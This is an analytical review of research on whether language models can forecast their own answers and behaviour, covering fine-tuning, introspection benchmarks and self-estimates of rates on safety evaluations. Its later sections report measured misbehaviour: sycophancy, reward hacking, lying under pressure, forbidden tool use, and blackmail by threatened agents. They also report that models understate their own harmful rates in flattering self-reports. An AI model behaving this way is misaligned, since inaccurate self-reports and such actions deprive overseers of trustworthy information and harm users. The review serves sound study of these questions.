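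Repeated guessing has an advantage over a stated percentage because the sampling temperature affects the guesses as well as the answers. At temperature 0.5, the cat/bear/bat split sharpens to about 78/20/2, so "a" is the second character 80% of the time. The 70/30 prediction sharpens too, to about 84/16, which is slightly off but closer than a written "70%" would be. However, someone who has to ask for 20 predictions could ask for 20 answers instead, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical application for this reason.

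### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues hypothesize that a model works out its answer internally and then reports a property of it, which they call *self-simulation*. In their example, the model has to predict the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". Some layers would arrive at "Fuji", and later layers would extract the "u". They take the calibration results to suggest that the model simulates several possible answers and their probabilities, not just the most likely one.

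The experiments measured only behaviour. Confirming the hypothesis would require examining the activations, for instance to see whether the model computes the same intermediate answer for the hypothetical question as for the plain one.

Llama 70B predicted the first character of its answer with 63.7% accuracy, the second with 47.7% and the third with 30.0%. Accuracy fell much more steeply for words, from 67.3% for the first to 12.2% for the second and 6.1% for the third. These results fit the idea that the model simulates its answer, because the third word depends on the first two and the model would have to generate all three internally. Some of the drop may also occur because later words are harder for anyone to guess.

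Self-prediction mostly failed for longer answers. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review, and the length of a response in words. Most models did no better than guessing the most common answer. This is expected if models predict their answers by simulating themselves, since a single forward pass can't simulate writing a whole story.

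### Predictions after a change in behaviour

A model might also predict its own answers by recalling facts about them that it memorised during training. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their self-prediction-trained GPT-4o again on 1,000 plain answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in the examples. This changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts too. In their illustration, a model that used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" now continues it with "China".

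On prompts where the relevant property had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Predictions based on memorised facts would have matched the old behaviour more often. If the model simulates its answer, its predictions should follow the new behaviour without further training, because the altered weights produce both the answer and the prediction.

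The effect was modest and varied across models. In the remaining 43% of cases, the prediction matched neither the old answer nor the new one. Llama 70B's predictions matched its new behaviour more often on average, but when it had to predict whether its answer would be among the named options, 69.6% of its predictions still matched the old behaviour. When Binder and colleagues used more than 1,000 of Claude's answers, the models lost the ability to predict themselves.

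### Giving in to "Are you sure?"

Models sometimes drop their first answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", which is a form of sycophancy. In the October 2024 version of their paper, Binder and colleagues tried to train models to predict when this would happen. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, against a 50% baseline, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. They accept that Llama had no advantage in predicting itself on this task.

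Without the cross-prediction control, 74.5% might have looked like good evidence of self-knowledge. Another model can apparently learn from examples when Llama gives in, perhaps because some kinds of question make this much more likely. This behaviour would also be harder to simulate than a country name, because the model would need to simulate its first answer and then its reply to the user's doubt.

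Training on the simpler properties did not carry over either. GPT-4o scored 50.9% on predicting the "Are you sure?" effect before training and 54.3% after learning to predict properties such as second characters. Binder and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. The trained model's overall score also stayed about the same on a broader benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, although it improved from 26% to 41% on a task about predicting its own tokens.

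### Similar models predict each other well

Llama might not need privileged access to itself to outperform GPT-4o on the simpler tasks. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that models may simply be good at predicting models that resemble them, and GPT-4o differs from Llama in training data and probably in much else. To show privileged access, a model would have to predict its own answers better than a nearly identical model predicts them.

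Song and two coauthors tested this with 21 open models, including versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They measured each model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. The prompted measure used the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2" to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

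For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they correlated A's prompted preferences with B's direct preferences across the sentences. Their analysis then amounts to a regression of this form:

$$r(\mathrm{Prompted}_A, \mathrm{Direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{Similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A=B]$$

The last term equals $\beta_2$ when A and B are the same model and zero otherwise. If models had privileged access, $\beta_2$ would be positive, because a model's replies would match its own preferences better than similarity predicts. Song and colleagues found no such effect in either the grammar experiment or a second one on predicting words. On grammar, a model's replies did not match its own preferences significantly better than they matched those of its seed variants or of other models in the same family. All the models identified the grammatical sentence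 more often than chance by both methods, but the two methods agreed only weakly.

Binder and colleagues have a good reply to Song and colleagues, who didn't fine-tune their models. Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before fine-tuning. Song and colleagues' question, "Which sentence is better English?", is also about English, and a model can answer it correctly without reporting how likely it would be to write either sentence. The question is closer to asking gpt-4o to describe a 70/30 mix than to asking how often it says A.

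The regression has a further weakness when similarity is measured as the correlation between two models' direct preferences, one of the two measures Song and colleagues used. Suppose A's replies reproduce its own preferences perfectly, and A's preferences correlate with B's at 0.95. Then A's replies correlate with A's preferences at 1.00 and with B's at 0.95. Similarity alone predicts both numbers, so $\beta_2$ is zero even though A has perfect access to its preferences. The comparison with other members of the same family avoids this problem. Together with the weak agreement between the two methods, it is better evidence than the regression that these untrained models weren't reporting their own probabilities.

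None of this rules out the objection for the fine-tuned models. The test with altered behaviour compared two closely related versions of GPT-4o, but it scored only prompts where their answers differed, so similarity would again favour the new version. A direct test would be to fine-tune two seed variants to predict one of them and see whether that one still has an advantage. If the models use self-simulation, the advantage should be small, because the other variant would usually get the same result by simulating its own answer. A small advantage would weaken the claim of privileged access, but the forecasts would be just as accurate.

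### Self-modelling and introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) takes a position between the two papers. Lindsey agrees that a model predicts itself better than other models predict it, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions. But Lindsey doesn't think the results show that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing, and would call this ability self-modelling or self-simulation, reserving "introspection" for access to internal states.

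Lindsey's conditions for introspective awareness make the difference clearest. A report about an internal state has to be accurate and depend causally on that state, and the dependence can't run through text the model has already written. The trained models' predictions plausibly meet these conditions, at least on the simple tasks. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the state *as* its own before reporting it. In the Mount Fuji example, the network needs to arrive at "Fuji" and extract a "u", but it doesn't need to represent "Fuji" as what it would say. It could treat the question as "What is the second letter of the next word?" and still be right.

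A model may be able to forecast its own answers accurately without meeting Lindsey's last condition, if it can simulate those answers with the right probabilities and put the probabilities into words.

### Training a stated probability

A proposal from 2026 suggests how to train that last step. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency across related outputs instead of judging each output separately. One kind of consistency is between a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself. In their example, the model states a probability $q$ that it will answer a question correctly. It then answers the question $N$ times, and its statement receives the score

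$$\mathrm{score}\left(q,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This trains the model to forecast its accuracy, which requires someone to supply the correct answers. It would be simple to adapt the method to self-forecasts by setting $a_i$ to 1 whenever the model answers A. Counting the As requires no outside source of truth.

Pres and colleagues specify that the score should be a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the model its best expected score when it states the true probability. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and forecasts a probability $q$ of answering A. The penalty after each answer could be the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome (1 for A, 0 for anything else), or the absolute difference.

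| Stated probability of A | Expected squared penalty | Expected absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The squared penalty is lowest at 70%, so it is a proper scoring rule. The absolute penalty is lowest at 100%, and training with it would teach the model to overstate its most common answer. For a true probability $p$, the expected squared penalty is

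$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when the forecast is right. Scoring the forecast against the average of $N$ answers divides the second term by $N$, so 20 answers reduce it from 0.21 to about 0.01.

With that second term, training could also reward the model for giving less varied answers. If it answered A every time and forecast 100% for A, both terms would be zero. Pres and colleagues warn of a similar problem with consistency training more broadly, where a model scores well by producing outputs that nobody wants. They suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour. For self-forecasts, a simple safeguard would be to collect the answers from a frozen copy of the model and train only the forecast, although this training might still change the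 model's answers.

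## Models forecasting the decision they will reach after reasoning

In the fine-tuning experiments of Binder and colleagues, models mostly failed to predict anything that depended on a long answer, and no model stated a probability as a number. In their benchmark Introspect-Bench, Naphade and colleagues ask models to predict the outcome of long reasoning and to state probabilities as numbers, without any training. A model reads an ethical dilemma with two options and states how strongly it will favor each one after reasoning step by step. It has to give these numbers without first writing out any reasoning.

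### Three prompts for each dilemma

| Measurement | Wording in the prompt | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer | "Think carefully through the scenario step-by-step", then "output your final probabilities" | $p$ |
| Forecast | "predict exactly how that future version of yourself will conclude" | $p'$ |
| Immediate answer | "Output your probabilities of taking action A vs action B" | $p^*$ |

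The reasoned answer and the forecast are both averages over ten runs. The forecasting prompt also includes instructions not to solve the dilemma yet and to focus on the model's "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model".

The model's immediate answer serves as a baseline. If a model answers a dilemma 80/20 both before and after reasoning, it can forecast its reasoned answer perfectly just by giving its immediate one. Naphade and colleagues therefore compare KL(p, p′) with KL(p, p*), and they count the forecast's improvement over the immediate answer as introspection.

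Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, one for each combination of six moral conflicts (such as loyalty against truth), five relationships, five settings and five complications (such as a choice that nobody can undo). Three models acting as judges then stated their own probabilities for each dilemma five times. Naphade and colleagues averaged each judge's five answers and kept the 196 dilemmas where the three averages had a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.2, meaning the average KL divergence of each judge's distribution from the mean of all three. A dilemma scores 0.33 and is kept if the judges' averages are 90/10, 90/10 and 10/90, but it scores 0 and is dropped if all three are 50/50. The filter therefore selects dilemmas on which models disagree with each other, and a given model may well favor the same option every time on a dilemma that passes.

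### The GPT-5.2 result

The main comparison uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoned answers collected at five settings of reasoning effort. Naphade and colleagues report that the forecast had a "much lower" mean KL divergence from the reasoned answer than the immediate answer did. They say this "definitively shows that models latently have access to long-term policy behavior". They describe the results as particularly striking in "certain large models", so the difference may be small or absent in others.

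### How a more even forecast lowers the KL divergence

A forecast can score better than the immediate answer on this measure even if it carries no information about the decision. Suppose the reasoned answer is 70/30. An immediate answer of 99/1 has a KL divergence of 0.78, while a 50/50 forecast has a KL divergence of 0.08, and anyone could make that forecast without reading the dilemma. The 50/50 forecast scores better than 99/1 whenever the reasoned probability of the favored option is below about 85%.

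The same thing can happen to an average over many dilemmas. For example, a model's immediate answer might be 99/1 on each of two dilemmas, but its answer after reasoning might be 70/30 on one and 95/5 on the other.

| Numbers given for both dilemmas | KL from 70/30 | KL from 95/5 | Mean KL | Mean TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 (immediate answer) | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 50/50 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
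| 80/20 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

A 50/50 forecast does better than the immediate answer on mean KL but much worse on total variation distance. An 80/20 forecast does better on both measures, and a model could produce it by softening every immediate answer by the same amount. Such softening might reflect a little self-knowledge, if the model has learned that its immediate answers are too extreme, but it might equally reflect a general rule that hard dilemmas call for moderate numbers.

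Weather forecasters have long separated these two ways of scoring well. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that the expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule splits into three parts. With lower scores counting as better, the split is

$$\text{expected score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability error}$$

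Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. Reliability error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the frequencies that follow them, such as a forecast of 99% for cases that average 82.5%. Resolution measures how much the outcomes differ between cases that received different forecasts. The same decomposition applies to differences in mean KL, since a forecast's mean KL is its expected logarithmic score minus a quantity that doesn't depend on the forecast. Each row of the table has the same forecast for both dilemmas, so each has zero resolution, and the fall in mean KL from 0.41 to 0.06 comes entirely from lower reliability error. Bröcker similarly notes that the long-run frequency of rain is always a reliable forecast but not a very informative one.

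The claim that GPT-5.2 has access to its later decision is a claim about resolution, meaning that its forecasts should be higher on the dilemmas where its reasoned answers are higher. One control would be to shuffle the forecasts among the dilemmas, which preserves their distribution but breaks any match with the reasoned answers. A stricter control would soften all the immediate answers by one fixed amount, chosen on a separate set of dilemmas. If the real forecasts beat those softened answers, they must contain information that the immediate answers lack. For GPT-5.2, Naphade and colleagues report only the comparison with the unsoftened immediate answer. One would expect their result whether the model had access to its later decision or merely hedged.

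### How much the reasoning changes

Hedging only helps if immediate answers are more extreme than reasoned ones, which isn't true of every model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested EF-32B, a model that forecasts real events, and found that reasoning concentrated its probability on its leading answer for about two thirds of the questions. On those questions, softening the immediate answer would have made it a worse prediction of the reasoned one. The experiment measured how EF-32B spread its probability over candidate answers, rather than percentages it stated for two options, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2's immediate answers are more extreme than its reasoned ones. Publishing the average immediate and reasoned answers on each dilemma would show this.

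When the researchers forced *EF-32B* to answer without reasoning, its answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of test questions and 56% of questions from early 2026. The immediate answer is therefore enough to forecast the model's answer to most questions, and the informative cases are those where reasoning can change the result. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) traces these by stopping a chain of thought after each sentence and generating many new continuations from there. In uncertain cases, the model decides during the reasoning, and small differences in its wording can greatly change the odds. Nobody can know that wording beforehand, so the best possible forecast gives the right frequency for each answer but not the outcome of a particular run.

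### What the ten reasoned runs measure

In Introspect-Bench, even the "actual" distribution comes from probabilities that the model states. The model ends each of ten reasoned runs with a pair of probabilities, and Naphade and colleagues average the ten pairs instead of counting the model's choices.

Ten runs can average 70/30 because every run ends with 70/30, or because seven end with 100/0 and three with 0/100. In the first case, the model mildly prefers A in every run and might well pick A every time it has to act, which would make its actual distribution over choices 100/0. This is possible because, as Wagner and Abend explain, confidence in an option isn't the frequency of choosing it. The task therefore tests whether a model can predict the numbers it will write, which is a forecast of its own output but not of how often it will choose each option.

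The forecasting prompt is also poorly suited to the divided case. The model must predict what one future run will conclude, and in this case the most likely conclusion is 100/0. That forecast has an infinite KL divergence when scored against an average of 70/30, so a model gets the worst possible score for answering the question as asked, when hedging would have scored well.

Averaging ten runs also leaves some noise. If a model's runs end at 90/10 half the time and at 10/90 the other half, the average of ten has a standard error of 0.13. Even a perfect forecast of 50/50 would then have a KL divergence of about 0.03. On average, this noise adds the same amount to the KL divergence of the forecast and of the immediate answer, so it can't explain the forecast's lead, but it makes results on single dilemmas hard to interpret.

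Sampling temperature could matter more. The benchmark's general settings use temperature 0 for most generations, and the description of the dilemma task gives no other value. At temperature 0, ten runs would repeat nearly the same reasoning, so their average would reveal little about other lines of reasoning the model might produce.

### Forecasts by other models

Naphade and colleagues also had the models predict one another. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This result pools the dilemmas with three other tasks, in which a model names a given word of its own next answer (such as the third), identifies which of several paraphrased prompts produced a response, or guesses a secret word from clues it wrote in a separate conversation. It therefore doesn't show that models predict themselves better on the dilemmas in particular.

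The choice of dilemmas suggests another explanation for any self-prediction advantage there. Models may give their own view of a dilemma whichever model they are asked to predict. They would then predict themselves fairly well and others poorly without any self-knowledge, because the filter kept dilemmas on which models disagree. The outside models had also seen no examples of the target's behaviour that could correct their predictions. Comparing how well each model's immediate answers and the outside forecasts predict its final decision would help test this explanation. So would asking what AI models in general would conclude, as in Blandfort and Pawar's generic-subject control.

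The published scores are hard to interpret. On the dilemma task, they range from 54.1% for Hermes 4 405B to 70.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, a much smaller model, so size alone doesn't explain them. A separate row labelled "Self Introspection" shows 68.7%. The other rows don't seem to be self-predictions. Naphade and colleagues write that Qwen3-235B predicts itself considerably worse than the other models predict themselves, but its row ranks third of ten on this task.

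One plausible reading is that each row shows how well a model predicts the whole group, and the separate row is the average for self-prediction. If so, self-prediction scores about six points above the average row on the dilemmas, but about four points below it on the paraphrased prompts and one point below it on the clues. Llama's row is also higher than the self-prediction row on the dilemmas, which matters because Song and colleagues' definition of privileged self-access requires a model to beat the best outside model, not just the average one.

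### Attention spread over the prompt

To explain the forecast's lead, Naphade and colleagues examined a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into scores for A and B, as if that layer were the last. In the example they plot, the scores for the forecasting and immediate prompts separated at layer 60. Each layer has a set of weights, called *attention*, that determine how much information the current token takes from itself and from each earlier token. At layer 60, the last token's weight on itself was 0.059 in the immediate prompt and 0.008 in the forecasting prompt.

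Across the dilemmas, attention at layer 60 was spread more evenly in the forecasting runs, with entropy higher by 0.53 on average. With natural logarithms, that is equivalent to spreading attention over about 1.7 times as many tokens. The forecasting prompt is longer, which may account for part of the increase. Naphade and colleagues call the effect *attention diffusion* and conjecture that it leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma, much as written reasoning would.

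They then gave the immediate run the attention pattern of the forecasting run, which accounted for 23.9% of the shift in the A and B scores between the two runs. This is good evidence that the attention pattern causes part of the change in the answer, but about three quarters of the change must come from elsewhere. The figure also doesn't show whether the answer moved closer to the one the model reaches after reasoning, because a shift towards 50/50 would be counted in the same way.

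The conjecture, if correct, weakens the case for self-knowledge, because the forecasting prompt would be making the model consider the dilemma more thoroughly, which it could do without using any information about itself. A prompt such as "weigh every consideration, then answer at once" would test this. If it lowered the KL divergence as much as the forecasting prompt did, the reduction would not depend on mentioning a future self.

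Naphade and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 general questions with a randomly assigned label as its first or second word. When they then asked what its first or second word would be, the model could name the label. They had restricted its output to the 50 possible labels, so it could also have got the first word right by starting its trained answer.

### Predicting what the reasoning will turn on

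*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment that does include a shuffling control. The paper defines a *crux* as a factual question on which a model takes different sides in separate runs, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. Like the frequency of an answer, a crux is a property of many runs rather than a single run.

Reber and colleagues had a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, predict the winners of 59 college basketball games, reasoning through each game nine times. In each run, the model read one of three scouting reports on each team. It then compared every pair of finished runs and listed the questions that divided them. Separately, it read all the reports but none of the runs, and predicted those questions. For each game, the researchers pooled 25 predicted questions with 25 discovered by comparing runs, and grouped those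 with the same meaning. On average, 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists. When the researchers shuffled the "predicted" and "discovered" labels among the same questions, the figure was 39.2%.

The predictions achieved about a third of the overlap that a second list of the same kind would have. Reber and colleagues describe this as doing worse than a random shuffle. That does not mean the predictions were worse than guesses, because shuffling the labels imitates two lists drawn from the same pool. A list of irrelevant questions would score close to zero.

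The predicted questions were also vaguer. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might decide the result, while its runs disagreed about details such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. A prompt that asked for more specific questions narrowed the gap from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the shuffled figure fell; the overlap stayed at about 17%. In tests with several models, a model predicted the cruxes of its own runs only marginally better, if at all, than those of another model's runs.

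These results are compatible with a good forecast of the average, since a model could predict that it usually ends near 70/30 without predicting which facts will differ between its runs. Reading one finished run identified those facts much better than asking the model in advance. Scored against the same discovered questions, the list from a single run fell 6.4 points short of its shuffled figure, while the model's predictions fell 26.8 points short of theirs.

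## Models estimating their own rates on nine behavioural evaluations

Most of the forecasts so far concerned a single prompt. People who deploy a model often care about its behaviour across a whole class of situations, such as how often it backs down when a user disputes a correct answer. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could forecast such rates on nine public evaluations. The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general.

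### Conditions and rates

In the sycophancy evaluation, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. Each subject is a *condition* with 20 questions, and its *rate* is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. A model that gets 16 law questions right and then abandons 4 of those answers has a rate of 25% for law.

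For the plain self-report, Blandfort and Pawar describe the situation, name the subject, and ask in how many of 100 such situations the model would change its answer. The score is the correlation between the replies and the measured rates across subjects, so a model does well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it changes its answer more often. Llama 3.3 70B replied 0% for every subject, which leaves the correlation undefined, and Blandfort and Pawar count it as zero.

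Five of the other eight evaluations measure accuracy on the same questions, demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points), lying under pressure, and use of a forbidden tool. Two more measure how often an airline service agent breaks company policy and how often it passes customers to a human. The last measures harmful acts, such as blackmail, by an agent whose goals are under threat. The twelve model entries come from six developers. Six entries are smaller models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered with and without reasoning.

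Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts on one set of conditions and kept another set, the *frozen test split*, for a single final evaluation, so that they could not try many prompts and report whichever happened to score best. For MMLU, they used 34 subjects for development and 23 for the test. They also wrote down thirteen expected results before the test. Nine held exactly, one held partly and three failed.

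A rate measured on 20 questions is noisy, so they estimated the noise ceiling by simulating repeat measurements of each rate. If two repeats correlate at 0.64, a perfect predictor would correlate with either one at √0.64 = 0.80. They dropped a model's results on an evaluation if the repeats correlated below 0.5 or if the model's behaviour never varied. This left 93 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation.

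### Adding information and removing the model

| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation | Median share of the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given a general description | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| The model, shown its own rates on other conditions | +0.19 | 0.23 |
| The model, shown the exact items | +0.24 | 0.27 |
| The model, shown the exact items but asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 | 0.36 |
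| Other models, shown the exact items and each asked about itself | +0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' measured rates | +0.53 | 0.69 |

Histories of measured rates improved the models' predictions about themselves, but other models could use the same histories at least as well. When Blandfort and Pawar gave the histories to Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, its predictions reached a correlation of +0.28, compared with +0.19 for the models reading about themselves. Sonnet 4 might just be a better reader, so they also had six of the models read each other's histories. On the development set, the correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own history and +0.25 when it read another's.

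The generic-subject control gives the same information but doesn't ask about the model. Accuracy didn't drop, and the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of asking about "you" runs from −0.10 to +0.03. When the questions gave only a general description, the generic version did better than the "you" version (+0.16 against +0.04).

One objection is that a model might answer the generic question by predicting what it would do itself, especially if the description still addresses it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person and found no difference between the two versions. But they left the test items unchanged, so a model could still work through them and report its own reaction in both cases. Comparing the predictions with the behaviour of different models is a better check. Each model's predictions from the exact items correlated at +0.27 with its own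 rates and at +0.25 with other models' rates. The difference should be larger if models were mostly reporting their own reactions.

Predictions based on other models' answers don't use the target model. The +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out individual errors, so it isn't clear evidence that other models predict the target better than it predicts itself. The comparison between +0.27 and +0.25 avoids this problem and supports the more modest claim that one model's answers are about as good as another's. The +0.53 for other models' measured rates shows how much behaviour the models have in common, and Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as a score that self-knowledge has to beat.

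They conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, which they apply to themselves. The plain self-reports fit this well. On demographic bias in the development data, the smaller models' reports correlated with each other at +0.74 but with the reporting model's own behaviour at only +0.35. Every model could learn such a theory from text about AI assistants. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason why models might not learn more than this from text: people have long experience of watching themselves act, whereas there is little written record of how a given language model behaves in hypothetical situations.

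The answers may still reflect a little self-knowledge. After controlling for the average behaviour of other models, predictions from the exact items had a remaining correlation of +0.12 with the model's own rates, mostly from the demographic bias and sycophancy evaluations. The correlation could also come from reading the items well in ways that the other models' average doesn't capture.

### How much of the behaviour is specific to one model

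The generic-subject control can only detect self-knowledge in behaviour that differs between models, so Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model:

$$\text{specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. For example, a correlation of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.90 give a specific share of 1 − (0.60/0.90)² = 0.56. The estimate is an upper bound on what a model could report about itself, and it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

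The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on MMLU, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for reward hacking. Failing to find self-knowledge on these two evaluations is therefore only weak evidence that models lack it. The share was highest, at about 0.97, for the airline agent's policy violations, where predictions from the items reached only +0.11. This evaluation had the most for a model to know about itself, but it is also one of the weakest tests, because it has only seven test conditions and the model saw only the opening of a long interaction.

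The demographic bias evaluation is more informative, with a share of 0.76 and 33 test conditions. The model sees everything relevant to each decision. Predictions about "you" and about AI agents in general both reached +0.26. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Blandfort and Pawar's conclusion, although they also found some remaining self-specific signal in this evaluation and one other.

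### The flattering bias

Models consistently made more flattering predictions when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. They also predicted higher accuracy for themselves than for agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, but they had predicted beforehand that self-reports would be too low, and self-reports were 19 points too low on average.

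The bias was largest for the forbidden tools. In every condition, every model said it would never use one, and the average self-report was 42 percentage points below the measured rate. Explaining exactly what the researchers were measuring made some denials worse. In the reward-hacking evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75% from a general description and 0% when the prompt described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points.

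Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models give inaccurate estimates because they deliberately misreport their rates. They used a survey technique in which the respondent reports only how many items on a list apply to it. Half the lists include the sensitive behaviour, so the difference in average counts gives an estimate of its rate without anyone admitting to it. On the six smaller models, these estimates had an average correlation of zero with behaviour. A few other methods produced estimates that tracked behaviour, but only for single models, so deliberate misreporting doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the inaccuracy. Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully separate it from ignorance.

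Another possibility is that "would you?" invites a different kind of answer. Blandfort and Pawar observe that it tends to produce a statement of policy ("I would not"), while the same question about AI agents produces an estimate of frequency. In the development data, changing only the subject from "you" to AI agents reduced the share of replies that were exactly zero from 72% to 49%. A model that states a policy may be giving an intended distribution rather than a self-forecast, much as gpt-4o described a 70/30 mix that it didn't produce.

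### Larger models

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear advantage over the smaller models. Some of them never misbehaved in the agent evaluations, so Blandfort and Pawar compared the two groups on four evaluations that don't involve agents. The larger models' self-reports were better by 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. With the exact items, they reached +0.36 and the smaller models reached +0.32. The larger models' predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched their own.

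The interval is too wide to rule out a modest benefit from scale. Across all twelve entries, models with higher MMLU scores gave somewhat more accurate self-reports, but the correlation of +0.48 was not significant. Turning on reasoning improved item-based predictions by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It improved their answers to the generic question even more, by 0.26 and 0.28, so the gain seems to come from more reasoning about the items.

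### Training on a behavioural record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models their own rates, using a separate set of yes/no questions in 151 categories. In each training example, they showed the model several questions of one kind, asked how many of 100 such questions it would answer yes to, and gave its measured rate as the correct reply.

They tested the result on 40 categories left out of training, using the model's *acquiescence gap*. This is how much more often the model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". The gaps differ between models far more than the raw rates do, so a general theory of AI assistants helps little in predicting the gaps.

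| Model | Before training | After training, scored on new behaviour | After training, scored on old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

After training, all four models predicted their own behaviour better, so deployed models' poor self-prediction isn't a fixed limit. But the training also changed that behaviour, by as much as 27 points on average for Llama. Scoring a trained model against its old behaviour can therefore misstate how well it predicts its current behaviour.

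Blandfort and Pawar's main example is Llama, which changed the most and which they say partly describes its old behaviour. Their figures contradict this, because Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. The figures do show the pattern for Qwen, whose predictions matched its old behaviour better.

The improvement was also narrow. Self-reports about demographic bias got better for all four models, but for three of them the average of other models also became a better predictor of their behaviour, because training had made that behaviour more typical. Subtracting the change in how well that average predicts leaves a gain of 0.07 to 0.29. Self-reports about sycophancy and accuracy did not improve consistently.

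### Training that moves its own target

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model answers yes to 60% of a set of questions, and researchers train it to predict "60%". If the training raises its real rate to 70%, that prediction is wrong. They could measure again and train on 70%, but that might change the rate again. The prediction is right only if training on a given rate produces a model that has that rate. Blandfort and Pawar ran a single round, so their results don't show whether the rate would stop changing after repeated rounds.

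Training labels can go out of date even when researchers try to keep the model's behaviour from changing. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" that shares its weights with the assistant, Qwen3.6-27B, and answers questions about it. The training included regular steps to pull the assistant's outputs back towards those of the original model. When the researchers sampled new answers to 60 of the prompts used to train predictions, only 70% of the training labels still applied. The median answer length had also fallen from 178 to 140 words. Some of the other 30% of labels would probably have failed on new answers from the original model too, so training does not account for all of them.

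However, a model's predictions about itself can sometimes track changes in its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer to a question would change if they removed a cue, such as a hint suggesting option A. The labels described the model's behaviour before training. A second term in the training objective penalised the KL divergence between the model's old and new answers, which limited the change in behaviour but didn't prevent it.

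When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals, even though no label had described that behaviour. Without the penalty, the model described its old behaviour better than its new one.

In further tests with hints, Guo and colleagues regenerated the labels throughout training and deliberately made some of them wrong. The model learned to describe its current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels matched that behaviour, but not when 60% or fewer did. They suggest that the model learns to explain its answer by reusing the computation that produced it. If so, mostly correct labels are enough to teach the model to do this, and later changes in its behaviour carry over to its explanations. Binder and colleagues found something similar when they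 altered GPT-4o's behaviour after teaching it to predict itself.

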